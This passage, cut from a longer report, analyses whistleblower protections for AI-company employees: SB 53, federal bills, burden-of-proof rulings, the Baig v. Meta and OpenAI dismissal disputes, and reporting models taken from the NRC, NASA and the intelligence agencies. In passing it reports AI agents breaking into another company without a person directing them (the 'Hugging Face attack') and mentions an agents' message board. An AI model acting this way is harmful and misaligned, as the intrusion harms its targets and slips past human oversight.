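The Senate Judiciary Committee's undated statement *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the attempt failed. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), published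 on 5 November, described the bill as still pending and did not name anyone who had objected.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of getting a vote.

### Could federal law override SB 53?

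A federal law could remove some or all of SB 53's protections, and SB 53's own terms state that it doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. No such law had passed by mid-September 2026. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as directing federal agencies to contest "onerous" rules and consider withholding funds. An executive order doesn't repeal a state law, so Californian employees kept their rights.

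The most important proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft that two House members released in June 2026. It would block, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. It would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

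Its sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none had reached the House floor, though the Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a combined vote in December. The office of his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, said the legislation would "federalize" California's frontier safety law. State rules on how people use AI would remain, as would general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

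Whether SB 53's whistleblower provisions would survive depends on the final wording. They apply only to frontier AI developers, so a company could argue that they belong to the safety law Congress meant to replace. An employee could answer that a rule against punishing whistleblowers regulates employment, not how companies build models. Section 1102.5 looks safer because it applies to every industry, although Saxena's summary of the exceptions doesn't include employment law.

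Even if section 1102.5 survived, it might protect fewer warnings. If the duty to publish and follow a safety framework disappeared, breaking a framework would no longer violate California law. A federal framework could restore most of that protection, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. But a warning about a catastrophic danger that broke no law would need separate protection. Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft contains some whistleblower protections, though they think Grassley's bill is stronger. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill, so he evidently doesn't see the two efforts as opposed.

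### Trade secrets, investors and the European Union

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives employees immunity from trade-secret lawsuits and prosecutions for certain confidential disclosures. An employee may give a secret to a government official or a lawyer if her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This lets her show her own lawyer a detailed memo before deciding what to do. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. But the immunity doesn't cover disclosures about a danger she thinks is legal, and it doesn't generally protect her from dismissal.

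SEC rules forbid anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the agency's staff, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers who complained about OpenAI's agreements in 2024 relied on such protections. The rules also apply to private companies, and in 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, over its separation agreements. Poor security doesn't in itself violate securities law, but lying to investors about it might. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court decided that the law behind these rules protects employees from retaliation only if they report to the SEC itself.

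The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects US employees of companies listed on a US stock exchange, such as Google and Meta, when they report suspected shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. It would also protect employees of OpenAI or Anthropic if their company listed its shares. Employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, and don't have to go to the SEC first. An engineer might be protected if she reported that her company had told investors it tightly restricted access to its model weights when she knew it didn't. She would have more trouble claiming protection if the company had warned investors that a state-backed thief could probably steal the weights.

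EU law comes closest to making weak security itself reportable. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to maintain an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the infrastructure they run on. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. An employee who reasonably believes that a model's security is inadequate can therefore report it as a breach of law, even if her company never promised better security.

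These EU rules also cover contractors. They allow an employee to disclose a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to reveal the breach. Each member state applies the rules through its own law. An employee in Dublin, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have offices, has a much clearer claim to protection than a colleague in San Francisco who sends the same memo.

### Four disclosures under these laws

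The table applies the US rules to four disclosures like those in the OpenAI disputes, as if each took place in California today. The answers are based only on the text of the laws. An employee whose disclosure qualified for protection might still have to show that she was dismissed because of it.

| Disclosure | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's rule on catastrophic danger | Federal bill, if Congress passed it |
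|---|---|---|---|
| A memo to a director about weak protection against espionage | Only if it reveals a violation and the director counts as having authority over the employee | Usually not, because espionage alone is not a listed danger | Probably yes |
| An email to an executive about unmonitored tests | Yes, if it reveals a violation, such as a broken promise in the safety framework | Yes, if a covered employee reasonably fears a catastrophe | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
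| A redacted paper sent to an outside researcher | No | No | No |
| A document given to a reporter | No | No | No |

The law may not protect the memo, both because of its subject and because it is addressed to a director. A board has authority over everyone in the company, but a single director usually can't give an employee orders, and a director who isn't an executive isn't the employee's colleague. A court might still decide that a director has enough authority to qualify as a recipient. Under the federal bill, the employee would need only a reasonable belief that the director worked for the company and could do something about the problem. Until that bill passes, the employee can reduce the risk by sending the memo through the anonymous channel and citing any promise in the framework that the company has broken.

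An employee may have no protection for a very serious warning if the company hasn't broken a promise. For example, she might warn a director that a foreign government could be about to copy the company's best model because nobody has paid for a second lock on the server. California law would let the company dismiss her for this if it had never promised a second lock and she couldn't connect the theft to one of the catastrophes listed in SB 53.

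The email went to a better recipient, since an executive normally has authority over employees or can investigate. An employee who had predicted the Hugging Face attack exactly would have described AI agents breaking into another company without a person directing them, which is one of the dangers SB 53 lists. But nobody has reported deaths or damage close to $1 billion from the attack, so to qualify, she would also have had to explain why agents capable of this might soon do something far worse. A court might accept that explanation, though it is a lot to require of someone who predicted the attack correctly. She would have a stronger case if she showed that the company had promised in its framework to monitor such tests.

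None of the three laws lists the outside researcher as a recipient. Removing secrets from the paper makes a trade-secret lawsuit less likely to succeed, but the researcher is still neither a public official nor someone inside the company. The laws don't list official evaluators such as METR either, so an employee who talks to METR's staff depends on her company's permission. If the company later decides that she exceeded that permission, as OpenAI did with Korbak, these laws give her little protection. When she suspects a violation, she can send the paper to the Attorney General and suggest an expert to assess it. LawAI thinks the state needs this kind of specialised help anyway.

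Telling a reporter is riskier than telling any other recipient. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Another section of the Labor Code, 232.5 (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code*, 2026), forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing their working conditions, and doesn't limit whom they may tell. It could protect an employee who tells a reporter that her team works through the night because managers won't hire enough security staff. But the section doesn't permit her to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information, so she would probably lose that protection if she gave the reporter an internal memo as proof.

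## How can anyone tell discipline from retaliation?

An employer may have a sound reason to dismiss an employee and also want to punish her for a warning. California courts therefore decide whether a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal and, if it did, whether the employer would have dismissed her anyway. Outsiders can ask the same two questions, but they rarely have the documents to answer them confidently.

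### What each side has to prove in California

Justice Kruger (2022), in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, explained for the California Supreme Court how a retaliation claim under section 1102.5 works:

1. The employee must show it is more likely than not that retaliation for her protected disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal.
2. If she does, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never made the disclosure.

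*California Supreme Court Confirms Worker Friendly Evidentiary Standard for Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, a summary by the law firm AALRR, explains that clear and convincing evidence has to show a high probability. The employer therefore needs much stronger proof than the employee. SB 53 sets the same two burdens for covered employees.

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's home improvement stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had requested, so that Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to an anonymous ethics hotline. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Some months later, the supervisor and his boss recommended dismissing Lawson for poor performance, and PPG dismissed him.

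A federal trial judge ruled for PPG using an older test, which required Lawson to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext. That was difficult because he had often missed his sales targets. Under the test Kruger described, Lawson could accept that PPG was unhappy with his sales and still win if his complaints had also contributed to his firing. California's legislature had adopted this test in 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, but some courts kept using the older one. Kruger decided only which test applied and left open whether PPG had retaliated.

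PPG worried that more meritless claims would go to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can still end a case early by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. She added that if employees' burden was too low, PPG should take that up with the legislature.

The employer's burden of proof matters especially at AI companies because nearly all the relevant records are confidential. OpenAI can tell the public that it found a "significant breach of trust" without describing the breach. But if an employee showed in court that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, OpenAI would lose unless it proved what the breach was and that it would have dismissed her for it even without the disclosure.

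### The federal rule in Murray v. UBS

The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report suspected shareholder fraud at listed companies, has nearly the same test. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously decided that an employee does not also have to prove "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like ill will.

Trevor Murray wrote research for customers of the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that leaders of a trading desk were pressing him to slant it. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk and later recommended removing him, though he had recently given Murray a strong review. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and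 sent the case back.

The ruling helps employees whose managers felt no malice. A manager may sincerely regret dismissing a good researcher he no longer trusts. But if he stopped trusting her because she made a protected report, he has still treated her worse for making it.

UBS and its supporters argued that employers would be held liable for innocent decisions. The Court replied that employers can avoid liability by proving they would have made the same decision about "an otherwise identical employee" who had not blown the whistle.

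The two rulings probably disagree less about intent than they appear to. Kruger wrote that a claim in California requires proof of intent. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, Justice Alito wrote separately in *Murray* that an employee must still prove intent in a limited sense, by showing that her protected conduct was a reason for the decision. Kruger's opinion is compatible with that reading, and she compared California's test with the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. But she wrote two years before *Murray*, and an employer in a California court could still argue that its employee has to prove something more.

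### When investigators find a real breach because they were looking at a critic

Suppose the engineer with the memo about the backup server reports to Compliance that the server breaks a promise in her company's safety framework. Because it alleges a broken promise in the framework, her report is a protected disclosure. An annoyed executive has investigators search her account. They find that six months earlier she sent a confidential slide to a friend at another company, and her employer fires her for sending it.

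She broke the rule, and the company may sincerely object to that. But it would never have known about the slide if she had kept quiet about the server.

If she can prove that her report prompted the search, she has a good argument that it contributed to the dismissal. The company's defence then depends on whether the court, when it asks what would have happened without the report, also assumes there was no search. The company will compare her with a colleague who sent the same slide and was caught. She will say that without her report the company would not have searched, found the breach or dismissed her. California's wording seems to favour her, because the employer's reasons must be "independent" and the dismissal must have been going to happen even without the protected activity. The "otherwise identical employee" in *Murray* helps the company a little more, since it can argue that an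 identical employee is one whose breach it also knew about. Neither court had to decide a case like this.

The company also has a good argument that if nobody could investigate an employee after she made a report, a spy could protect himself by filing one. It would also have a strong defence if its ordinary monitoring of all employees would have flagged the slide the following week. It would need to prove that with records of how the system worked, not just a general statement that it takes leaks seriously.

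### Evidence that separates the explanations

No single fact usually settles why an employer dismissed someone, but five kinds of evidence help:

| Evidence | Suggests discipline | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company was already acting on the problem before the warning | Trouble began soon after the warning |
| Written reasons | A document from the time names the rule and the breach | The company gives no reason, or writes one after a dispute starts |
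| Consistency | The company gives the same reason to the employee, the public and a court | The reason changes when somebody challenges it |
| Colleagues | The company dismissed people who did the same thing and had criticised nobody | Such people kept their jobs |
| Origin of the investigation | An outside event or routine alert led to the employee | Someone she had criticised asked for it |

Timing is the easiest of these to establish and probably the easiest to misread. Murray's strong review shortly before his removal helped him, because it made a sudden decline in his work hard to believe. Lawson's scores seem to have started falling before he complained, which helped PPG. An employee who expects to lose her job may also decide she has little to lose by speaking up, so a warning can come shortly before a dismissal without causing it.

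Thorough disciplinary records are weaker evidence of legitimate discipline than they look, since a company that plans to get rid of a critic can prepare the paperwork carefully. Inconsistent reasons for the discipline are stronger evidence of retaliation, although adding detail to an earlier explanation doesn't necessarily change it.

The best evidence is often how the company treated colleagues who committed a similar breach but hadn't raised a warning. If critics who broke no rule kept their jobs, that shows only that the company tolerates criticism. There may be no comparable colleague if only three or four people do the job, and an employee can rarely see other people's disciplinary records unless she sues.

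Investigators also need to know who asked for the inquiry and what that person knew. A manager who had never heard of a warning can't have meant to punish an employee for it, but he may have relied on the advice of somebody who knew about it.

### Can an employer in California look at an employee's phone?

Section 980 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring or asking employees to hand over a password for a personal social media account, open the account in the employer's presence, or reveal its contents. The law defines "social media" to include emails, text and instant messages, and online accounts generally.

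The section makes an exception for misconduct investigations. An employer may ask an employee to reveal personal messages if it reasonably believes they are relevant to an allegation that she broke the law or committed misconduct, but it may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The employer may also demand the password to a device it issued.

Chats with a suspected leaker fit this exception fairly well. By Balesni's account, OpenAI's investigators wanted his Signal messages with one named person, which is much easier to justify than an open-ended search of someone's phone. But the exception refers to asking an employee to "divulge" messages. It doesn't mention asking her to open an account while investigators watch, which the section separately forbids. An employee could argue that she may hand over copies and keep her phone locked. A company could answer that the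 exception preserves its existing right to investigate, and that showing the messages on the phone is one way to divulge them.

An employer may not punish an employee for refusing an unlawful request, but section 980 does not protect her if the request was lawful. In a meeting with investigators, she may have no good way to tell which it is. California's constitution also gives people a right to privacy that binds private employers, though courts weigh it against the employer's reasons for intruding.

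These limits can also help expose retaliation. To rely on the exception, a company needs an allegation of misconduct, and it will usually have a record of who made the allegation and when. If that record predates the employee's warning, the company has a much better explanation for the search.

### Attaullah Baig's case against Meta

Attaullah Baig's lawsuit shows how long a court can take to reach these questions. Baig began working on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, in 2021. He says Meta dismissed him for warning that WhatsApp protected users' data badly. Meta says his work was poor.

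*Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises Baig's complaint. Baig says a simulated attack in September 2021 showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers could move or steal user data without leaving a trace. In October 2022 he told senior WhatsApp leaders about this and five other failures. He said that the company had no complete list of the data it held and that intruders took over about 100,000 accounts a day. According to Claims Journal (2025), he also said WhatsApp had far fewer security engineers than companies of a similar size. He alleges that managers then spent two years downgrading his reviews, micromanaging him and sabotaging his projects.

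The later events were closer together:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Baig wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and its general counsel, alleging legal violations and falsified security reports |
| 22 November 2024 | Meta gave him a verbal warning |
| November 2024 | He reported Meta to the SEC |
| December 2024 | He told Zuckerberg about the SEC report |
| Early 2025 | He told Meta that he had complained of retaliation to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department |
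| February or April 2025 | Meta dismissed him |

These dates come largely from Baig's side. Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) puts the dismissal in February, while the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop gives 11 April. Meta may have told him in February and ended his employment in April.

Meta dismissed Baig in February, less than two months after he told Zuckerberg in a December letter that he had gone to the SEC. That timing suggests retaliation, but Meta had already given Baig a warning in November. Unless someone at Meta had found out about the SEC earlier, the November warning wasn't a punishment for going there. It could still have been a punishment for his letter of January 2024 or for the security warnings he gave WhatsApp's leaders before that.

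Meta told SecurityWeek that several senior engineers had independently judged his work below expectations. This would be strong evidence if they had reviewed the work themselves without knowing about his complaints, but much weaker if they had relied on assessments by managers he had criticised.

The two sides even disagree about his job. Baig calls himself WhatsApp's former head of security. A company spokesman told Bloomberg Government that he was a junior engineering manager with several directors above him. Baig's lawyer responded with emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. His seniority may affect how much executives knew about his reports, though his title doesn't show whether his work was good.

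Meta says OSHA found no retaliation, and SecurityWeek saw documents from Meta that appear to confirm this. Baig said in his lawsuit that the Labor Department had reached no final decision on his complaints after more than 180 days. Both can be true because Sarbanes-Oxley lets an employee contest OSHA's findings, and take the claim to federal court if the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days. The court then considers the claim afresh, so OSHA's finding doesn't bind the judge, though it helps Meta's public case.

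Baig sued in September 2025, and at first he lost. After a hearing on 19 March 2026 (Daily Journal, *Former WhatsApp cybersecurity chief's whistleblower suit dismissed*, 2026), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case on 23 March but let him try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Baig had not described violations of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules in enough detail, or set out the elements of fraud. His reports also did not concern Meta's internal accounting controls (Kim, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, 2026).

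By September, the court had narrowed Baig's lawsuit but accepted that some of his reports could count as protected, because he had plausibly alleged that he reported violations of SEC rules (Berg, 2026, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*). In October, Meta argued that even the fourth version of his complaint did not show that the people responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his protected reports (Eslinger, 2026, *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*).

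The judge rejected that argument on 27 November. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* that Meta and three executives must face the claim because Baig plausibly alleged they knew or suspected he had accused Meta of misleading investors about its privacy programme.

This is a real but limited success for Baig, because at this stage a judge assumes that an employee's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. More than a year after he sued, the rulings have been about what Baig reported and who knew about it. The court has not yet decided whether his work was poor or whether Meta would have dismissed him anyway.

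### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026. Her concern was product safety, not the theft of models or secrets. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised child-safety concerns weeks before her dismissal. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the radio station KFGO.

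Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove Beiermeister's dismissal was retaliation. They are right about outsiders, but California's test is a little more favorable to employees than their remark suggests. If her objections were protected disclosures, she would have to show that they contributed to her dismissal, but not that the discrimination complaint was false. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the complaint alone. It would help most to know when the colleague complained. If he complained before she opposed the launch, OpenAI's explanation would be much more plausible, although the company could still have punished her more harshly than it would have punished someone else.

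### The evidence in the OpenAI disputes

Aschenbrenner's memo to the board probably wasn't a protected disclosure, so he would have a difficult legal claim. If it had been one, his account of what OpenAI told him at the final meeting would answer both questions in the California test in his favour. A note from someone else at the meeting could support or defeat that argument.

The other evidence about him is mixed. The timing is much stronger evidence of retaliation for the HR warning than for the dismissal. The comparison with colleagues who shared ideas with outsiders supports a finding of retaliation only if their documents were as sensitive as his. The company's complaints about him don't contradict one another, and an employer can have four reasons for a decision.

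It counts in OpenAI's favour that a news report had given it an actual leak to investigate before it dismissed the three researchers in October 2026. However, OpenAI gave the three no explanation in writing and changed the wording of its public one, which counts against it.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it treated colleagues who did the same things. A useful comparison would be an employee who used Signal with an outside evaluator but had not argued with management about monitoring. The employees who signed the petition for a slowdown and kept their jobs are the wrong comparison, because nobody has said they broke rules on information.

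The missing documents differ for each person:

| Person | Document | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | The text of the HR warning | Whether HR objected to his going to the board or to what he wrote about China |
| Aschenbrenner | The request that opened the investigation | Whether OpenAI was looking for a leak or looking into him |
| Aschenbrenner | Notes of the decision to dismiss him | Whether he would have received only a warning if he had never sent directors the memo |
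| Korbak | OpenAI's instructions for dealing with METR, and its records of other staff who used Signal | Whether he broke a rule that the company enforced |
| Balesni | His permission to talk to Greenblatt | Whether it covered the document as well as the conversation |
| Wang | Her requests to IT, her message to the executive and the inbox logs | Whether she opened one email by mistake or read the inbox repeatedly |
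| Beiermeister | The discrimination complaint, with its date, and the findings | Whether the complaint came before her objections and justified dismissal |

The investigators' file would be the most important evidence in the cases of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing, at least for Korbak and Balesni, if the file begins with the news report, moves to Greenblatt and then lists everyone who had been in touch with him. But if it begins with a manager who was tired of arguing about monitoring and proposed their names, proof that they used an unapproved app would not be enough to rebut the charge of retaliation. OpenAI would still have to show that it would have dismissed someone else for the same thing.

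## What rules could protect both company secrets and security warnings?

A company can keep its secrets and still hear serious warnings if employees can take the full details to someone who is allowed to see them and has no stake in the decision the employees are criticising. US intelligence agencies, the nuclear regulator and the aviation authorities have tried to arrange this, with mixed success. An AI company would have to adapt their rules, but it can learn from what went wrong with them.

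### The intelligence agencies' "urgent concern"

US intelligence officers can go to prison for giving classified information to a newspaper. But members of Congress can't oversee secret programmes unless somebody tells them what is going wrong. In 1998 Congress therefore set up a way for intelligence employees and contractors to report problems to it "while safeguarding the classified information".

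The procedure is for an "urgent concern". ODNI's *Making Lawful Disclosures*, guidance from the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, defines this to include serious or flagrant problems, abuses and violations of law. A difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify. A report goes through these steps:

1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government. If one of the inspector general's staff receives it, the U.S. Code (2021) gives that person seven days to pass it on.
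2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general must send it to the Director of National Intelligence, according to ODNI.
3. The Director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees in Congress, and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first notify the Director and follow instructions on keeping the information secure.

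The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) reports that Congress has given inspectors general sole authority to decide whether a concern is urgent. For a long time, it was unclear who had the final say. In 2019, an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers disagreed.

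Employees who suffer reprisals can ask for an outside review only after exhausting their own agency's process. Excluding policy disagreements would be a bigger problem at an AI company, because executives could describe almost any complaint about weak security as a disagreement over spending.

### Formal dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power, has a procedure for disagreements of this kind. A *differing professional opinion* is a formal objection to a technical, legal or policy position the agency has already adopted. A separate process covers positions still in draft.

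Under the NRC's (2023) directive, an employee normally tries to settle the matter informally first. If that fails, she files a form that explains her objection, what could happen if the NRC ignores it, and what the agency should do instead. A panel reviews the form. It usually has three members, including one from a list she may provide, and the chair can't be her boss or her boss's boss. The panel and the employee agree on a written summary of the dispute, and the panel should not consider her motives or qualifications. It reports to a senior official, who makes the decision. She can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

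The NRC forbids managers and colleagues from punishing anyone for taking part in the programme, and managers may not count participation against someone in a performance review. These rules cover the agency's own staff and contractors, while a federal statute protects workers at the power plants. But a supervisor may continue an "unrelated" disciplinary case against a participant, so people can still dispute the real reason for a punishment. Participants must also carry out the decisions they objected to. A manager can submit an opinion for a participant who wants to conceal her identity, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous opinions.

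The panel can only advise. The head of the office that issued the disputed document usually makes the final decision, and has a reason to defend the document. The process is also slow: the NRC aims to decide within 27 weeks (135 business days) and to settle any appeal in about 15 more weeks. Officials can act sooner if public safety is in immediate danger.

Managers can also influence who sits on the panel. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, describes a dissent over letting the Palo Verde nuclear plant run with a backup generator out of service. The employee got one of his candidates onto the panel, management chose the other three members, and a majority sided with management. *Obstruction of Injustice*, from the same group, describes a panel that sided with the employee. He or she thought the NRC had wrongly cited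 the Cooper plant in Nebraska for five violations, so that dissent favoured the plant's owner.

### NASA's confidential reports from aircrews

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident, which the airline reported only to its own staff. The incident foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a voluntary reporting programme, but pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a system run by NASA as a neutral third party, and NASA began taking reports in April 1976 (NASA's *CALLBACK*).

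Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the person who sent it. NASA returns the part of the form with the person's name, destroys the original and puts anonymous versions of selected reports in a public database. When analysts spot a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather and to move it closer to the runway.

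NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in 2023, or about 408 every working day. Aircrews evidently trust the system, but they also have a selfish reason to use it. The FAA may still find that someone who sent a report broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
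- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

This waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so it wouldn't stop an airline from disciplining a pilot. NASA also has no power to fix the hazards it hears about, and it has lacked the money to study them all. The system's director said in an older InvestigateWest article that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that only 20% of reports received full processing.

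A similar system would help AI companies most with honest mistakes and near misses. An engineer who left a server unprotected could report her own error, and other companies could check for the same weakness. It would help less with complaints about management, because when only a few people are cleared for a secret project, the person who complained is easier to identify than a pilot would be, even with the name removed.

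### Does internal reporting work?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) provides the best evidence on company hotlines. It covers nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. NAVEX, which makes the reporting tool Anthropic uses, supplied the data. The researchers could see the type of problem in each report and how often managers looked at it, but not what the employee had written. More than half the reports were about HR matters such as harassment, and 8.1% were about workplace safety.

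Companies that received more internal reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less in both. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of a 2018 draft paper, estimates that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4% lower total settlements. That increase is roughly the gap between an average company and one in the busiest sixth.

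These results count against the common fear that a busy hotline is a sign of a badly run company. If serious misconduct were driving both reports and lawsuits, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. But the results don't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Good managers may both encourage reporting and avoid trouble in other ways, and the draft found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. The researchers controlled for differences such as company size, but they couldn't assign good hotlines to some companies at random.

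NAVEX Global's *Strength in Numbers* (2018), a marketing paper based on the draft, admits that well-run companies may simply encourage reporting. It still tells customers that more internal reporting is "always better", which the study can't show.

Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of security, because nobody sues when a spy copies a model's weights undetected. A hotline can do harm if managers don't act on what they hear. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), a laboratory experiment, tested what happens when an organisation punishes misconduct only mildly and hesitantly. It warns that a hotline may give the false impression that a company follows the rules. An AI company could create a similar impression by logging every security warning but fixing very few of the problems.

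### A written right to contact directors

An AI company could promise to let any employee write to a board member about safety or security without asking a manager first. Aschenbrenner says HR warned him for doing this, and OpenAI's published policy still does not make clear whether employees may do it.

A right to warn the board directly would put few company secrets at risk if employees sent only a summary and directors read it on the company's own system. The larger burden would be on directors' time, since they can't investigate every worry of a large workforce. A company could reasonably ask employees to talk to a manager first, with an exception like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for cases where circumstances prevent it.

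Some employees would use the right to reopen technical arguments they had already lost. The NRC deals with this by refusing to reconsider an issue without significant new information. A company could also formally honour the right but discipline people for their tone. HR's reported complaint about how Aschenbrenner wrote about China shows how easily that could happen, so the promise should cover clumsy wording as well as honest mistakes. Executives should be free to add comments to a warning, as the Director of National Intelligence can, but not to hold it back.

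### Named recipients and approved messaging

A written list of approved outsiders could prevent disputes like the one over Korbak and Balesni, who asked OpenAI for clear rules. The list would have to name individuals, the subjects they may hear about, and the documents they may receive. Listing only "METR" would not have settled what Ryan Greenblatt could hear, because he was a contractor for METR on only one subject.

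Every person on the list is another target for a spy. A list can also slow down an urgent conversation, because there may be nobody on it who is allowed to hear about an employee's new kind of problem. Somebody should therefore answer employees' questions in writing within a day, and the company should not later punish an employee who followed the answer. Without such answers, employees could easily stretch a permitted topic such as "agent behaviour" to include a model's architecture.

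A company could also make the list too short to be useful, or quietly remove a critic's favourite evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, makes a similar objection to the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, arguing that under voluntary rules a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". The accord includes a promise to work with an independent auditor. A board committee could limit this problem by approving changes to the list and recording the reasons for them.

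Conversations with people on the list should take place on an approved, encrypted service that keeps the messages. Such records might have settled the dispute over Korbak's and Balesni's deleted Signal messages. But an archive of frank discussions about security would be a valuable target for hackers. The hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 found design details in an internal discussion forum.

NASA destroys original reports because it needs to know only about the hazard, while the NRC keeps its dissent files for 30 years. An AI company needs to keep records long enough to resolve a dispute over discipline, and could delete them once the deadline for a lawsuit has passed.

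Managers might search the archive for critics, and employees who expected this would stop using the service. Investigators should therefore need a specific written allegation and approval from someone outside management before they open the archive. Employees could still leak information by phone, so the archive would be more useful for clearing innocent employees than for catching leakers.

### An ombudsman with access to secrets

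An ombudsman is an official who examines complaints independently of management. At an AI company, the ombudsman would need clearance to read everything, including model architectures and descriptions of security flaws. The engineer with the memo about the backup server could then show all her evidence to someone able to judge it, without having to decide which outsider to trust.

If the teams that saw the agents' message board in May and June had both reported it to the same ombudsman, that person might also have noticed the pattern at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

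The intelligence agencies' deadlines would work fairly well here. The ombudsman would have 14 days to decide whether a warning was credible, and executives would have another seven days to send it to the directors with their comments. The ombudsman should have the final say on what counts as serious, and complaints that security is legal but inadequate should qualify.

This access would make the ombudsman one of the people in the company whom a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit or hack. The office would also need technical specialists, each with access to more secrets than almost any ordinary employee. This security risk is probably the strongest objection to having an ombudsman. A company could reduce it by letting the office's staff read material only in a secure room and by logging what they open, though executives should not see those logs, which could identify the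 people who complained.

Executives could defeat the arrangement without openly opposing it, by appointing a friend as ombudsman, delaying clearances or keeping the budget small. The board should therefore choose the ombudsman, set the budget and have the sole power to end the appointment. Some complaints would also be frivolous. Stubben and Welch mention that employees about to lose their jobs for poor work might file reports to gain legal protection. An ombudsman who can read the personnel file should be able to close such cases quickly.

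### Written reasons and independent review

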